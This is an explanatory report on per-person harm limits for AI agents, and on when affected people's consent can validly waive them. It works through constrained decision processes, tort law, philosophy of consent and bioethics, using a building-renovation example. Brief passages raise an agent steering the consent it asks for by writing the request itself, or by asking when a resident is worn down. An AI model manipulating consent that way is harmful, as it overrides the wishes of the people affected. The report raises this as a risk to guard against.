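# Consent as a waiver of per-person harm limits on AI agents

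## Harm limits, side effects and the reason to let people waive them

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions with little supervision. Its actions nearly always change more than the task requires. Researchers call these extra changes side effects, and for about a decade work in AI safety has looked for ways to keep the harmful ones small. One way is to set a harm limit for each person the agent's actions affect, which is the most harm the agent may cause that person, however much others would gain if it caused more. Medicine, contact sport and building work all have protections of this kind, and the protected person can often set them aside. A waiver is an act by which someone raises or removes their own harm limit, and the usual ground for honouring it is that the person has consented.

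In this report, the user is the person who gives the agent its task. An affected person is anyone the agent's side effects fall on, including the user. A bystander is an affected person who is not the user and has no dealings with the agent.

### What counts as a side effect

A robot has to push a box across a room as fast as it can. Its designers gave it an accurate model of how long each route takes but forgot to include the rug, so it pushes the box over the rug and dirties the rug. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives this example and defines negative side effects as undesired effects that the agent's model leaves out. This report uses a wider definition, in which a side effect is any change the agent causes that is not part of its task, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A discussion of consent requires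 the wider definition because people can only agree to an effect that someone has foreseen well enough to describe to them.

Software agents have side effects too. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The other users are bystanders who never dealt with the agent, and even the company that runs the service cannot tell whose agent it is.

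Not every side effect is worth preventing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) says, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it," and *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes the line with approval. Some technical methods nonetheless penalise the agent for any departure from a baseline state of the world. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that such a penalty may fall on welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. Whether a change is harmful, and how harmful, depends on the people it affects.

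### A limit for each person

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The standard model, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the one with the highest expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs, which are counted separately from the reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a version in which the agent looks for the highest expected reward among the policies that keep each expected total cost at or below its own limit.

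Nothing in this model ties a cost to a person. To get a limit for each person, the designer gives every affected person a cost of their own, much as the decision process in *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) has a separate reward function for each stakeholder. Write hᵢ for the harm that the agent causes person i, and dᵢ for the most it may cause. The harm limits are then

hᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every affected person i.

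Under a penalty on total harm, by contrast, the agent subtracts some multiple of everyone's summed harm from the value of its task, so a large enough gain can outweigh any harm to anyone. The agent in *Be Considerate* makes the same kind of trade-off, since Alamdari and colleagues add other people's expected future returns to its reward, scaled by what they call caring coefficients.

One of their experiments shows how an agent trades its own reward against another's. Two agents share a small grid world with a single key, and each needs the key to finish its job. If the first agent keeps it, the first scores −24 and the second −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by ninety. The first agent's best policy is therefore to return the key if the coefficient on the second agent's reward is above 1/90, or about 0.011, and to keep it if the coefficient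 is below that. Weighing the two rewards works very well when helping requires only a small sacrifice.

It does less well when being considerate means giving up many points. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells another example, in which the shortest path to an exit runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points if someone treads on her flowers. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the agent tramples them. At 1 it takes the longer path. At 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also sends a third party the long way round. But none of these settings guarantees the owner protection, because an agent with the same coefficient will go through the flowers if the detour is long enough.

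*Be Considerate* also has variants that do not simply add up people's rewards. One rewards the agent according to how well the worst-off person would fare, and another gives no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. Both still trade the result against the agent's own reward, and Alamdari and colleagues concede that the best policy under the second might cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. They also note that, in every scheme of this type, different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and it is hard to know which coefficients would correct for that. A limit for each person avoids this problem because the agent never has to convert one person's harm into another's.

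There are separate reasons not to judge a policy only by the total harm it causes. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two policies that each cause one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people out of 100,000. The first policy's victims are chosen at random, while the second's all belong to one identifiable and disadvantaged group. Almost nobody regards these policies as equivalent, even though the total harm is the same. Nor would almost anyone equate a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, although the expected total is the same.

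The textbook constraint applies to *expected* cost. Suppose an agent draws lots among three people and exposes the loser to 27 hours of noise. Each person's expected noise is 9 hours, so a ceiling of 10 expected hours allows the lottery, even though one of them is certain to get 27. To protect each person, a limit has to apply to the harm that person actually suffers, or at least to the probability that this harm exceeds the ceiling. The usual formulation also discounts later costs, which makes little sense for noise, because an hour of drilling in the sixth month is as loud as one in the first week.

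Measuring harm also requires a baseline. Beckers and colleagues measure harm as how far the actual outcome falls below either a default level of wellbeing or the outcome of an alternative action, whichever is lower. The choice of alternatives can change the result considerably, as the example below shows.

The argument for a hard limit over a penalty is that a limit can provide a guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, recommends keeping "what we want" separate from "what must not happen" because penalties on reward rarely provide guarantees. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) similarly argues that, in collective decisions, a right that is not up for trade should narrow the permitted options before anyone adds up preferences. An agent can still try to maximise total welfare within such limits. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals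 the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive ways of maximising summed welfare subject to bounds on the harm to individuals or groups. In their model, each person's welfare is a linear function of the system's overall impact, so a floor under one person's welfare excludes every possible impact on one side of a straight boundary, and the system picks the best impact that remains.

The case against a hard limit is that it rules out an option that exceeds one person's ceiling by a minute just as surely as one that exceeds it by a week, however much others would benefit. Sometimes that person would not have minded going over it.

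### The renovation

An agent is managing the renovation of a block of flats, scheduling the contractors, the machines and the order of the work. Three residents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, live there throughout. Harm is measured in hours of loud noise at home, and each resident has a limit of 10 hours. The agent has found four plans. A plan's value measures how well it does the task, including how early it finishes.

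| Plan | Value | Noise for Ana (hours) | Noise for Ben (hours) | Noise for Chloe (hours) | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 9 | 8 | 9 | none |
| F1 | 100 | 25 | 8 | 14 | Ana's, Chloe's |
| F2 | 70 | 18 | 8 | 9 | Ana's |
| F3 | 60 | 9 | 16 | 9 | Ben's |

The table and the 10-hour limits both count noise from a baseline of silence, which treats "no renovation at all" as one of the alternatives. By that measure, F1 does Ana 25 hours of harm. If the work had to happen and the four plans were the only options, Beckers and colleagues' definition would put F1's harm to her at 16 hours, because even the best plan for her involves 9 hours of noise.

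An agent that penalizes total noise would add up each option's hours of noise (26 for Slow, 47 for F1, 35 for F2, 34 for F3) and subtract a fixed number of points per hour from the option's value. It picks F1 if the penalty is below 2.5 points an hour, F2 if it is between 2.5 and about 3.3, and Slow if it is higher. These thresholds depend on how much the options are worth. If F1 were worth 200, the agent would choose it even at 4 points an hour, and Ana would have 25 hours of noise because other people had more to gain.

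Under the fixed limits, this arithmetic doesn't matter. F1 breaks two limits and F2 and F3 break one each, so Slow is the only plan left, and it would be even if F1 were worth a million.

Now suppose that Ana is away on most weekdays, or is sick of living on a building site, and would gladly accept 18 hours of noise to have the work finished sooner, as it would be under F2. Ben would still have 8 hours of noise and Chloe 9, the same as under Slow. Only Ana's limit rules out F2, and it exists to protect her, which she doesn't want. The agent with fixed limits still chooses Slow, because its decision problem doesn't include her wishes.

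Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the smallest loss of task performance needed to avoid a side effect altogether by solving the task freely, solving it again with every offending action disabled, and taking the difference. For the renovation, disabling every action that exceeds a resident's noise limit gives a loss of 100 − 40, or 60 points. In their simulations of box-pushing and driving, when the side effects were avoidable at all, the loss was typically within 15 per cent of the task's expected cost. If the loss were always that small, there would be little reason to ask people to waive their limits, but the reason to ask grows as the loss does.

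### Whose tolerance counts

People differ in which side effects they will tolerate. Saisubramanian and colleagues include this in their definitions by making the penalty for a side effect depend on a tolerance parameter that varies from user to user. They observe that if keeping the box off the rug makes the job take ten times as long, the user may prefer a bit of dirt. They allow this trade only for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. They also cite a study with human subjects by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein (2021), which found that users are generally willing to make small changes to their surroundings to lessen an agent's side effects, as one might by rolling up the rug before the robot starts.

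That finding is encouraging, but it covers only users. The owner of the box-pushing robot gets both the dirty rug and the quick delivery, so when she tolerates the dirt, she accepts a harm to herself for her own benefit. Ana may benefit somewhat from an early finish, but somebody else gave the agent its task, and somebody else may get most of the value. The users of the slowed-down web service get no benefit. The agent can't learn from the user's tolerance setting how much noise Ana will accept, and it would be odd to let the user decide that for her.

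The obvious remedy is to ask the person affected. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) argues that ideally anyone an agent's action may adversely affect should consent to it. He links this to the volenti principle, the old maxim that one does not wrong a person by doing what that person has agreed to. He also complained that AI research had used consent without any way to represent it or reason about it. Making an agent's permitted plans depend on what people say raises three questions.

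Singh's conditions for valid consent include freedom from coercion, true and complete beliefs, and an honest request. Ana's "yes" counts for little if she thought "some extra noise" meant an afternoon of it, or if she agreed because she feared losing her lease.

Whether an agent can ask for consent depends partly on how many people its actions affect. It can easily ask three residents, but the price-monitoring agent could affect thousands of bystanders, and nobody has a list of them. Even in a small group, the agent should not ask everyone about every permission, and querying algorithms can select the ones worth asking for.

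The agent may have produced Ana's answer itself. It can run a plan worth 70 if she agrees, but its best plan otherwise is worth 40, and it writes the message that tells her about the noise.

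## The volenti principle and what a waiver changes

The volenti principle, which Singh invokes, is more than two thousand years old. Aristotle concluded in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people can willingly suffer harm but not injustice. He suggests that injustice requires harming someone both knowingly and against that person's wish. In his example from Homer, Glaucus gives Diomedes gold armour worth a hundred oxen in return for bronze armour worth nine. Glaucus loses heavily, but Diomedes does him no injustice, because it was up to Glaucus whether to give the armour away.

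The jurist Ulpian stated the idea as a rule of Roman law in the early third century AD. In a passage in the *Digest*, the emperor Justinian's compilation of legal writings, he discusses a son who agrees to be sold. He says the father may sue but the son may not, because a willing person suffers no *iniuria*, which in this part of Roman law meant an insult or outrage. So Ulpian could accept that the sale left the son worse off and still deny that anyone had wronged him.

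### Knowing about a risk and agreeing to it

In English law the maxim, as *volenti non fit injuria*, became a defence against claims for damages. If the injured person had agreed to run the risk, the defendant owed nothing. For a time employers used it fairly easily against injured workers, arguing that a man who knew his job was dangerous and kept turning up must have accepted the danger.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected that argument in *Smith v Baker & Sons* (1891). Smith held a drill in place while two other men took turns hitting it with a hammer. Next to him, another gang loaded stones into a steam crane that swung over where he stood, and a stone fell on his head. He knew the practice was dangerous and had complained about it, but he carried on working. Atiyah (1965), in *Causation, Contributory Negligence and Volenti Non Fit Injuria*, summarises the ruling as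 holding that knowledge of a job's dangers cannot by itself show that the worker agreed to take the risk of the employer's negligence. According to *Salmond on Torts*, as quoted by the legal research company Alexi, such knowledge may be evidence of an agreement, "but it is nothing more".

The test for the defence was already fairly clear. In *Osborne v London and North Western Railway* (1888), Mr Justice Wills required a finding that the plaintiff had agreed to the risk "freely and voluntarily, with full knowledge of the nature and extent of the risk". Few employers could meet that test. Atiyah describes a 1944 case in which a council sent a dustman out with a horse it knew to be dangerous, despite his protests. The Court of Appeal refused to treat him as willing, and for twenty years the defence seemed almost useless to employers against workers' claims.

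The volenti principle revived with *Imperial Chemical Industries Ltd v Shatwell* (1964). George and James Shatwell were brothers and experienced shotfirers, quarry workers who set off explosive charges. They had to test the wiring of some detonators, and regulations required them to do it from shelter. The company had lectured its men on the danger and severely disciplined one who ignored it. A third man had gone to fetch longer wires and would have been back within minutes. George suggested testing the detonators without waiting, James agreed, and the explosion injured them both. George then sued the company, arguing that it was liable for James's part in the accident. The lower courts awarded him half his damages. The House of Lords gave him nothing, because he had agreed with James to do exactly what injured him.

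Smith and George Shatwell both knew the risk. Smith objected but kept working because it was his job, while George proposed the test himself, would not have earned more by taking the short cut and could have waited. Suppose the renovation agent tells Ana that F2 would mean 18 hours of noise, and its records show that she opened the message but did not reply. Ana is then in Smith's position, because the agent has evidence that she knows about the noise but none that she accepts it.

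The judges in *Shatwell* inferred the brothers' agreement from what they did, and Atiyah points out that the judges moved between the ideas of agreement and "voluntary assumption of risk". A worker who wanders into a dangerous part of the premises for no good reason has taken a chance, but he hasn't clearly agreed to anything with anyone. Courts have to work out afterwards what such conduct meant, whereas the renovation agent is deciding beforehand and can ask whether someone agrees.

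### Releasing someone from a duty

Early in the twentieth century, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated several things that lawyers called rights. If someone has a claim-right, somebody else owes them a duty. Someone with a privilege has no duty to refrain from the act. Someone with a power can change these relations by their own act. Consent is a power in Hohfeld's sense. While Ana's limit stands, the people who deploy the agent owe her a duty to keep the noise at or below 10 hours. When she agrees to more, she ends part of that duty.

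The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this power magical. Her best-known line, which Simons quotes in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, is that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". In *The moral magic of consent* (1996), she contrasts consent, which creates rights for others, with promising, which creates obligations for the person who promises.

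Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, thinks such descriptions are too strong, because consent does not by itself make an act permissible. On his account, valid consent cancels a duty owed to the consenter that rests on the consenter's claim-right. The other person then no longer wrongs the consenter by breaking that duty, but may still have other duties to the consenter or to other people. Healey avoids the word "privilege" because it can mean either having no duty to a particular person or having no duty to anyone.

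An older disagreement concerns whether consent removes the duty at all. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes eight accounts of consent. On six of them consent removes the duty, while on the other two it only prevents the person who gave it from complaining later, and the act may still be a serious wrong. English judges have been similarly divided. *Assumption of Risk and Negligence* (1957) cites some who held that the plaintiff's consent cancels the defendant's duty of care, and others who held that no question of consent arises until the plaintiff has shown negligence.

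This difference matters a good deal for an agent with harm limits, although Atiyah suspected that it was largely academic because the injured person loses either way. The agent avoids every plan that exceeds a limit, whether or not anyone would complain afterwards. If Ana's consent only barred her from complaining, F2 would still breach the duty to her and the agent should still avoid it. The agent can add F2 to its options only if her consent releases the agent from that duty.

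A release is also weaker than a request. Judith Jarvis Thomson and others have made this point, and Healey gives the example that if he consents to your touching his knee, his consent gives you no reason to touch it. Ana's waiver makes F2 available but adds nothing to its value of 70. If the agent later found a quiet plan worth 80, it should use that plan instead.

### What a harm limit measures

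Joel Feinberg, who wrote a four-volume work on the moral limits of the criminal law in the 1980s, distinguished two senses of "harm". In the first, a person is harmed when anyone or anything sets back their interests. In the second, one person harms another by wronging them. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) gives Feinberg's version of the volenti maxim, which holds that someone who has fully consented to an act "cannot be wrongfully harmed" by it. The act may still harm them in the first sense.

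The limits in the renovation apply to harm in the first sense. F2 exposes Ana to 18 hours of drilling whether or not she consents. Her consent changes whether the hours above her limit wrong her. A waiver should therefore change only the limit that the agent compares its measurements with, not the measurements themselves. If the agent recorded Ana's harm under F2 as zero because she had agreed to it, the record would be false.

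An act can set back someone's interests without wronging her. In Healey's example, you do not need a person's consent to buy the last cinema seats, even if she badly needs to see the film for a school project. An act can also wrong her without setting back her interests, as when you borrow her car while she is on holiday, refill the tank and return it undamaged, which is another of Healey's examples. The noise limits allow for the first kind of case, because the agent may cause each resident up to 10 hours of noise without asking. A harm limit does not cover the second kind, even though such acts also need the person's consent. If the agent sent a surveyor into Ana's flat while she was out and he left everything as he found it, he would have caused her no hours of noise. She would still have good reason to object, and her consent to 18 hours of drilling would not answer that objection.

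### Removing a limit, raising it or selling it

Ana can waive her limit by removing it, so that h has no ceiling for her. She can also raise it, say from 10 hours to 18, or replace it with a duty to compensate her, so that the agent may exceed 10 hours as long as somebody pays her for each extra hour. For the first two kinds of waiver, the table below gives the plans that remain within everyone's limits and the one an agent choosing by value alone would pick.

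| Waivers | Plans within the limits | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | Slow (40) |
| Ana raises her limit to 18 | Slow, F2 | F2 (70) |
| Ana removes her limit | Slow, F2 | F2 (70) |
| Ana raises hers to 18, Chloe raises hers to 14 | Slow, F2 | F2 (70) |
| Ana and Chloe both remove their limits | Slow, F1, F2 | F1 (100) |
| Ben raises his limit to 16 | Slow, F3 | F3 (60) |

If Ana accepts 18 hours, the agent may use F2 but not F1, which would give her 25. Removing her limit has the same effect here only because Chloe's limit still rules out F1. If Chloe later removed hers too, Ana would get 25 hours. She would get 60 if the agent found a new plan that gave her that many and the others fewer than 10. A ceiling of 18 hours protects her against plans nobody has thought of yet, and an agent that keeps searching for better plans is likely to find some.

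*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) is a well-known treatment in law and economics of replacing a limit with a price. It describes three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it if they pay a value set by someone else, usually a court. If the entitlement is inalienable, even a willing holder cannot sell it. An ordinary harm limit that a person can waive works like a property rule. If she chooses compensation instead, she exchanges that protection for a liability rule. This is a waiver only if the choice is hers, because an agent that may exceed anyone's limit as long as it pays doesn't need their consent.

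Suppose that Ana and Chloe both agree to compensation, and that compensating each hour above 10 subtracts c points from an option's value. F1 exceeds Ana's limit by 15 hours and Chloe's by 4, so its value falls to 100 − 19c. F2 exceeds only Ana's limit, by 8 hours, so its value falls to 70 − 8c. Slow stays at 40. The agent chooses F1 if c is below about 2.7, F2 if c is between that and 3.75, and Slow if c is higher. If F1 were worth a million points, the agent would choose it at almost any value of c, and Ana would hear 25 hours of drilling.

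Compensation therefore brings back the trade-off that the limits were meant to prevent, but only for people who have agreed to it. Unlike a penalty on total noise, compensation pays Ana for what she puts up with.

The common-law defence corresponds most closely to a waiver that removes both the limit and compensation. George Shatwell lost even the half of his damages that the lower courts had allowed him. Lord Pearce observed in *Shatwell* that courts have become more reluctant to find consent, which would leave the plaintiff with nothing, because they can now divide the loss between a careless plaintiff and a careless defendant. Compensation might also be paid in advance. Atiyah reports Lord Reid's suggestion that a worker might expressly agree to an unsafe system of work in return for a higher wage, though the House did not decide whether such an agreement would hold.

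### Other people's limits

A waiver changes only the limit of the person who gives it. In the notation of the previous section, Ana's consent alters d for Ana and no one else. A plan that exceeds two people's limits needs a waiver from each of them, and stronger consent from one cannot make up for the other's refusal. Even if Ana begged the agent to use F1, it would still have to leave Chloe at 10 hours or fewer.

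Ulpian's son is an early example, since his consent ended his own claim but left his father free to sue. Healey gives simpler examples. In one, a woman lets a friend eat her salad, but the friend has promised someone else not to touch it. If he eats it, he wrongs the person he promised but not the woman. In another, two surgeons consent to have sex with each other when they should be operating to save a patient's life. They don't wrong each other, but both seriously wrong the patient.

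He also considers a beautiful painting whose owner gives someone permission to destroy it. There may be a duty to preserve great art that is owed to nobody in particular. If so, no individual can release anyone from it. The renovation could raise a similar problem if the quickest plan involved knocking out a historic staircase. Even if all the residents agreed, their consent might not be enough to make that permissible.

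A waiver can affect other people even when it leaves their limits alone, because it changes which plan the agent chooses. Hurd notes that the use of these powers can significantly affect the lives and liberties of others. F2 gives Ben the same 8 hours of drilling as Slow, but suppose it gave him 10. His limit would permit that, and Ana's decision would have given him two more hours without anybody asking him. On Healey's view, he would have suffered a setback without a wrong, as long as his right against the noise begins at 10 hours, so it matters where the limit is set. A designer who sets limits high because people can always refuse a waiver overlooks the extra hours they may get because of their neighbours' waivers.

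### Whether waived harm still counts

So far the agent has chosen among the permitted plans by their value alone. An agent might also have a penalty for harm, so that it still prefers to cause less harm within the limits. Suppose it subtracts 3 points for every hour of noise, and Ana and Chloe have removed their limits. Ben has kept his, which rules out F3. The agent's choice then depends on whether the noise Ana and Chloe hear still counts in the penalty.

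| Plan | Value | Score if everyone's hours count | Score if only Ben's hours count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | −38 | 16 |
| F1 | 100 | −41 | 76 |
| F2 | 70 | −35 | 46 |

The agent chooses F2 if it counts everyone's hours, but if it leaves out the two people who waived, it chooses F1 by a wide margin, and Ana has 25 hours of noise instead of 18. It still chooses F1 if it counts Ana's and Chloe's first 10 hours and leaves out only the hours that needed their consent. F1 then scores 16 points, against −11 for F2 and −38 for Slow.

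The strongest case for leaving the hours out comes from Michelle Dempsey's *Victimless Conduct and the Volenti Maxim* (2013). She argues that valid consent gives the other person an "exclusionary permission", a permission to disregard certain reasons. Her central example is a punch. The pain it would cause is normally a reason not to throw it, but if the person being punched consents, the puncher may disregard that pain without wronging her. On this view, the renovation agent may choose F1 as though the drilling in Ana's flat did not matter.

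Healey thinks that Dempsey has misidentified what consent acts on. On Dempsey's account, someone needs another person's consent when an act calls for justification and at least one reason against it comes from that person's wellbeing. That would seem to require consent for buying the last cinema seats but not for borrowing someone's car and returning it in perfect order. Healey concedes that a broader notion of wellbeing might handle the car case, although he finds little sign of one in Dempsey's text.

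On his own account, a right that is in force gives other people a reason to refrain from an act and stops them from weighing certain considerations for themselves. A surgeon may not consider how much good your kidney would do somebody else. She also doesn't separately weigh your interest in running your own life, because your right already stands in for that interest and she would be counting it twice. Once you consent, she may consider the benefits that your right had excluded, but she also has to consider your interests directly, since the right no longer stands in for them.

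This fits an agent with limits and a penalty very closely. While Ana's limit stands, the agent does not compare the value of F1 with her dislike of drilling, because her 10-hour limit rules out F1 regardless of either. Once she waives the limit, the benefits of finishing early can count in favour of F1, and her 25 hours of noise count against it. Healey explicitly says that the consenter's interests still bear on whether the act is justified. By his account, the agent should count everyone's hours and choose F2.

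Another of his examples supports the same conclusion. A patient consents to either of two operations, and the surgeon believes the first would be much better for him. If she performs the second, she wrongs him despite his consent, because she also has a duty to look after him. Suppose Ana has accepted 18 hours of noise and the agent finds two plans of equal value, one with 12 hours for her and the other with 18. An agent that leaves her hours out is indifferent between the plans, which nobody who agrees to *up to* 18 hours expects.

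Dempsey's view also has an implausible result in this case. As Healey reports it, the puncher avoids wronging the person he punches only if he uses his permission to disregard the pain. An agent that went on counting Ana's hours would not be using its permission, so it would wrong her by carrying out F2, while a less considerate agent that ignored her comfort and gave her 25 hours would not.

Her account is more useful where it identifies two kinds of case in which consent fails to change the moral quality of an act. In one, the person acts for sadistic reasons, which is unlikely to apply to a scheduling program. In the other, the person acting is insensitive to whether the other person has consented. An agent with only a penalty on total noise is similarly insensitive, because if F1 has the highest score, it will carry out F1 whether or not Ana agrees. An agent with a limit for each person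 needs her answer before it can go ahead.

It is better to keep waived harm in the objective and adjust its weight only on evidence of how bad the harm is for the person who suffers it. Ana, for example, may have agreed because she is rarely at home and doesn't mind the drilling. If the agent then uses a less valuable plan to spare her noise she would not have noticed, she gains nothing and others lose 30 points. That is a reason to count her hours for less, because they bother her less, and the agent could learn this by asking how much she minds. It can't infer this from her waiver alone, because people often agree to things they dislike, for money or to help a neighbour. Even a small change in weight can change which plan the agent chooses. With Ben's hours still at 3 points, it switches from F2 to F1 as soon as Ana's and Chloe's hours count for less than 2.5 each.

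### Limits that nobody can waive

People cannot waive some legal protections. *Shatwell* is usually remembered for restoring consent as a defence in employment law, but the judges also restricted its use. The company could rely on George's agreement with his brother James because it had done nothing wrong itself. Lord Pearce said that an employer who neglects precautions required by Parliament cannot rely on a worker's agreement to bear the loss. Viscount Radcliffe added that people should not in general be able to sign away a statutory protection where there is "any element of public advantage" in keeping it. Atiyah notes that an Act of 1948 would also have made the agreement void if George had made it with the company to excuse James's negligence.

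The criminal law goes further. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords upheld, by three votes to two, the convictions of a group of men who had injured one another in private during consensual sadomasochistic sex. Nobody had complained to the police. The Lords held that consent is no defence to causing actual bodily harm unless there is a good reason to make an exception, as there is for surgery or organised sport. Such rulings remain controversial. *Consent to Harm* (2009) examines whether violations of dignity, as distinct from physical injuries, should count as harms to which a person cannot consent. *Pain Please*, an American law review note, proposes changing the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, to make consent a defence.

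Neither side of the debate over waivers can fully rely on John Stuart Mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes his statement that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", which strongly supports a general right to waive protections. But in *On Liberty* (1859) Mill also argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the reason to respect a person's choices is his liberty, and this choice would end it. His argument covers acts that destroy a person's ability to make further choices. It does not obviously extend to bruises, and it gives little reason to forbid a few extra hours of drilling. Victor Tadros, a philosopher of criminal law, has defended a broader restriction, arguing that even valid consent does not always make it permissible to do someone serious harm.

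In the renovation, a non-waivable limit is a second, higher limit that no resident can raise. Suppose it is 20 hours. Ana can still accept 18, so F2 remains possible. But F1 is ruled out even if all three residents ask for it, and the best available plan is worth 70 instead of 100. The objection is that this is paternalistic, because Ana is an adult, the noise is in her own home, and the agent's designer is overriding her choice for her own good.

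Feinberg conceded much in reply to objections of this kind. He thought the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary". This justifies checking whether Ana has understood the request and answered freely, but it doesn't support a fixed ceiling that would bind her even if she passed every check.

David Velleman's argument supports a fixed ceiling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that closing off the option of voluntary euthanasia could increase patients' autonomy by freeing them from family pressure to choose it. Similarly, if a tenant, Ana, can waive her limit, her landlord can pressure her to do so, and she will have to explain herself if she refuses. A limit that no tenant can waive protects her and others from that pressure, including those who would find it hardest to refuse. But it also prevents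 people from waiving the limit when they would have done so freely and gained by it.

How much that drawback matters depends on what the limit protects. Twenty-five hours of drilling are unpleasant but temporary, and a rule against accepting them would block many sensible agreements to prevent a few bad ones. A fixed limit makes more sense for permanent hearing damage, since a resident who regretted agreeing to it could not undo it. The agent's designers could reasonably let residents waive limits on the hours of noise while keeping a fixed limit on its loudness. The designers will not control every limit, because a statute may restrict building noise even if the residents consent. The agent needs to know which limits are fixed before it asks anyone for a waiver, so that it does not lead Ana to think her consent could lift one of them.

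## When consent to an agent's side effects is valid

Ana's "yes" lifts her limit only if her consent is valid, and most of the philosophical debate about what makes consent valid concerns medicine. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, reports a common view in bioethics that sets five conditions. The person must have the capacity to decide, the asker must disclose the relevant facts, and the person must understand them, choose voluntarily, and give her consent. Dougherty means his own conclusions to hold outside medicine too, so it is reasonable to apply them to a block of flats.

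### Capacity

Most adults can easily decide whether to put up with some drilling, but the renovation agent deals with residents by text message and learns little about them. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) describes a sociable middle-aged man with early-onset Alzheimer's disease that doesn't appear in his medical record. He agrees to a procedure, but he can't hold the considerations in mind long enough to weigh them. His consent is invalid, even though his doctor might be justified in going ahead. The renovation agent has less information than the doctor, and can't even be sure that Ana, rather than her fourteen-year-old son, tapped "agree" on the family tablet.

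An agent can also impair a person's capacity to give the consent it relies on. In one of Dougherty's cases, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes people think less clearly and care less about risks, and the patient then agrees to an operation. The physician cannot rely on that agreement, because his own conduct produced it. Although drilling is not a sedative, an agent that asks Ana for more hours in the evening after a long day of noise, when she has a headache and wants the messages to stop, is taking advantage of a state it put her in, so it should ask before the work starts.

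### What the agent has to disclose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three standards that courts have used to decide what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires the doctor to disclose what doctors customarily disclose. The reasonable-person standard requires the doctor to disclose what a reasonable patient would find relevant. The individual standard requires the doctor to disclose what this particular patient would find relevant given her own values, even if those values are unreasonable.

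Under the professional standard, a builder would only have to give the customary notice, which might list the dates of the work and the working hours. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from that standard, partly because doctors turned out to have no settled custom about disclosure, and software agents that run building sites have even less of a custom. A reasonable resident would also want to know the total hours of loud noise, the times of day it would occur, and above all that the Slow plan would give her 9 hours of it instead of 18.

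Suppose Ana, who is away on most weekdays, gives violin lessons at home on Saturday mornings, and F2 puts six of its 18 hours on Saturdays. A notice written for the reasonable resident could leave out the Saturday hours. Under the individual standard, the agent has to mention them if it has any reason to think they matter to her. Millum and Bromwich describe a patient who is terrified of beards and joins a trial without knowing that its lead investigator has one. They argue that his consent is valid because his doctor had no reason to think a beard would matter to him. An agent with access to Ana's calendar does have a reason to think Saturdays matter to her, so it has to mention the Saturday hours. An agent therefore has to disclose more to Ana when it knows more about her.

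A doctor with a full waiting room would find the individual standard hard to meet. Software can meet it much more easily, because it can ask every resident whether there are times when noise would be a particular problem and write each of them a different message. The drawback is that the same knowledge would help the agent persuade them. Still, the individual standard seems right for an agent that can meet it so easily, as long as the message stays short, since medical consent forms sometimes list so many risks that patients take in none of them.

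### Disclosing an uncertain forecast

Dougherty compares two researchers who each give a patient a radium enema. The first, in 1900, discloses every danger he knows of but does not know that the radioactivity is dangerous. The second, in 2000, knows about the danger and keeps quiet. Only the second researcher's patient can complain that the researcher's silence invalidated the patient's consent. Dougherty explains this by arguing that anyone who asks for consent has "facilitative duties" to put the other person in a good enough position to decide. These duties cover only what the asker can reasonably be expected to know.

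Millum and Bromwich reach the same verdicts for a different reason. They argue that a doctor exercises illegitimate control over a patient's decision when she withholds a risk that she has reason to think he would care about, but not when she is unaware of the risk herself. Like Dougherty, they conclude that if the patient has already learned of the hidden risk elsewhere, the doctor has treated him badly but his consent is still valid, because her silence didn't affect it.

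A forecasting agent is rarely in the position of either radium researcher. Suppose the 18 hours for F2 is an average, and the agent sees a 60 per cent chance of 14 hours and a 40 per cent chance of 24, depending on whether there is old concrete behind a wall. Ana will hear either 14 or 24 hours of noise, not 18, so an agent that mentions only the average is withholding a risk it knows about. It is also asking her for the wrong permission, because if her limit applies to the noise she actually hears, raising it to 18 leaves a 40 per cent chance that F2 will break it. The agent needs her to accept 24 hours, and it should tell her that 14 is more likely.

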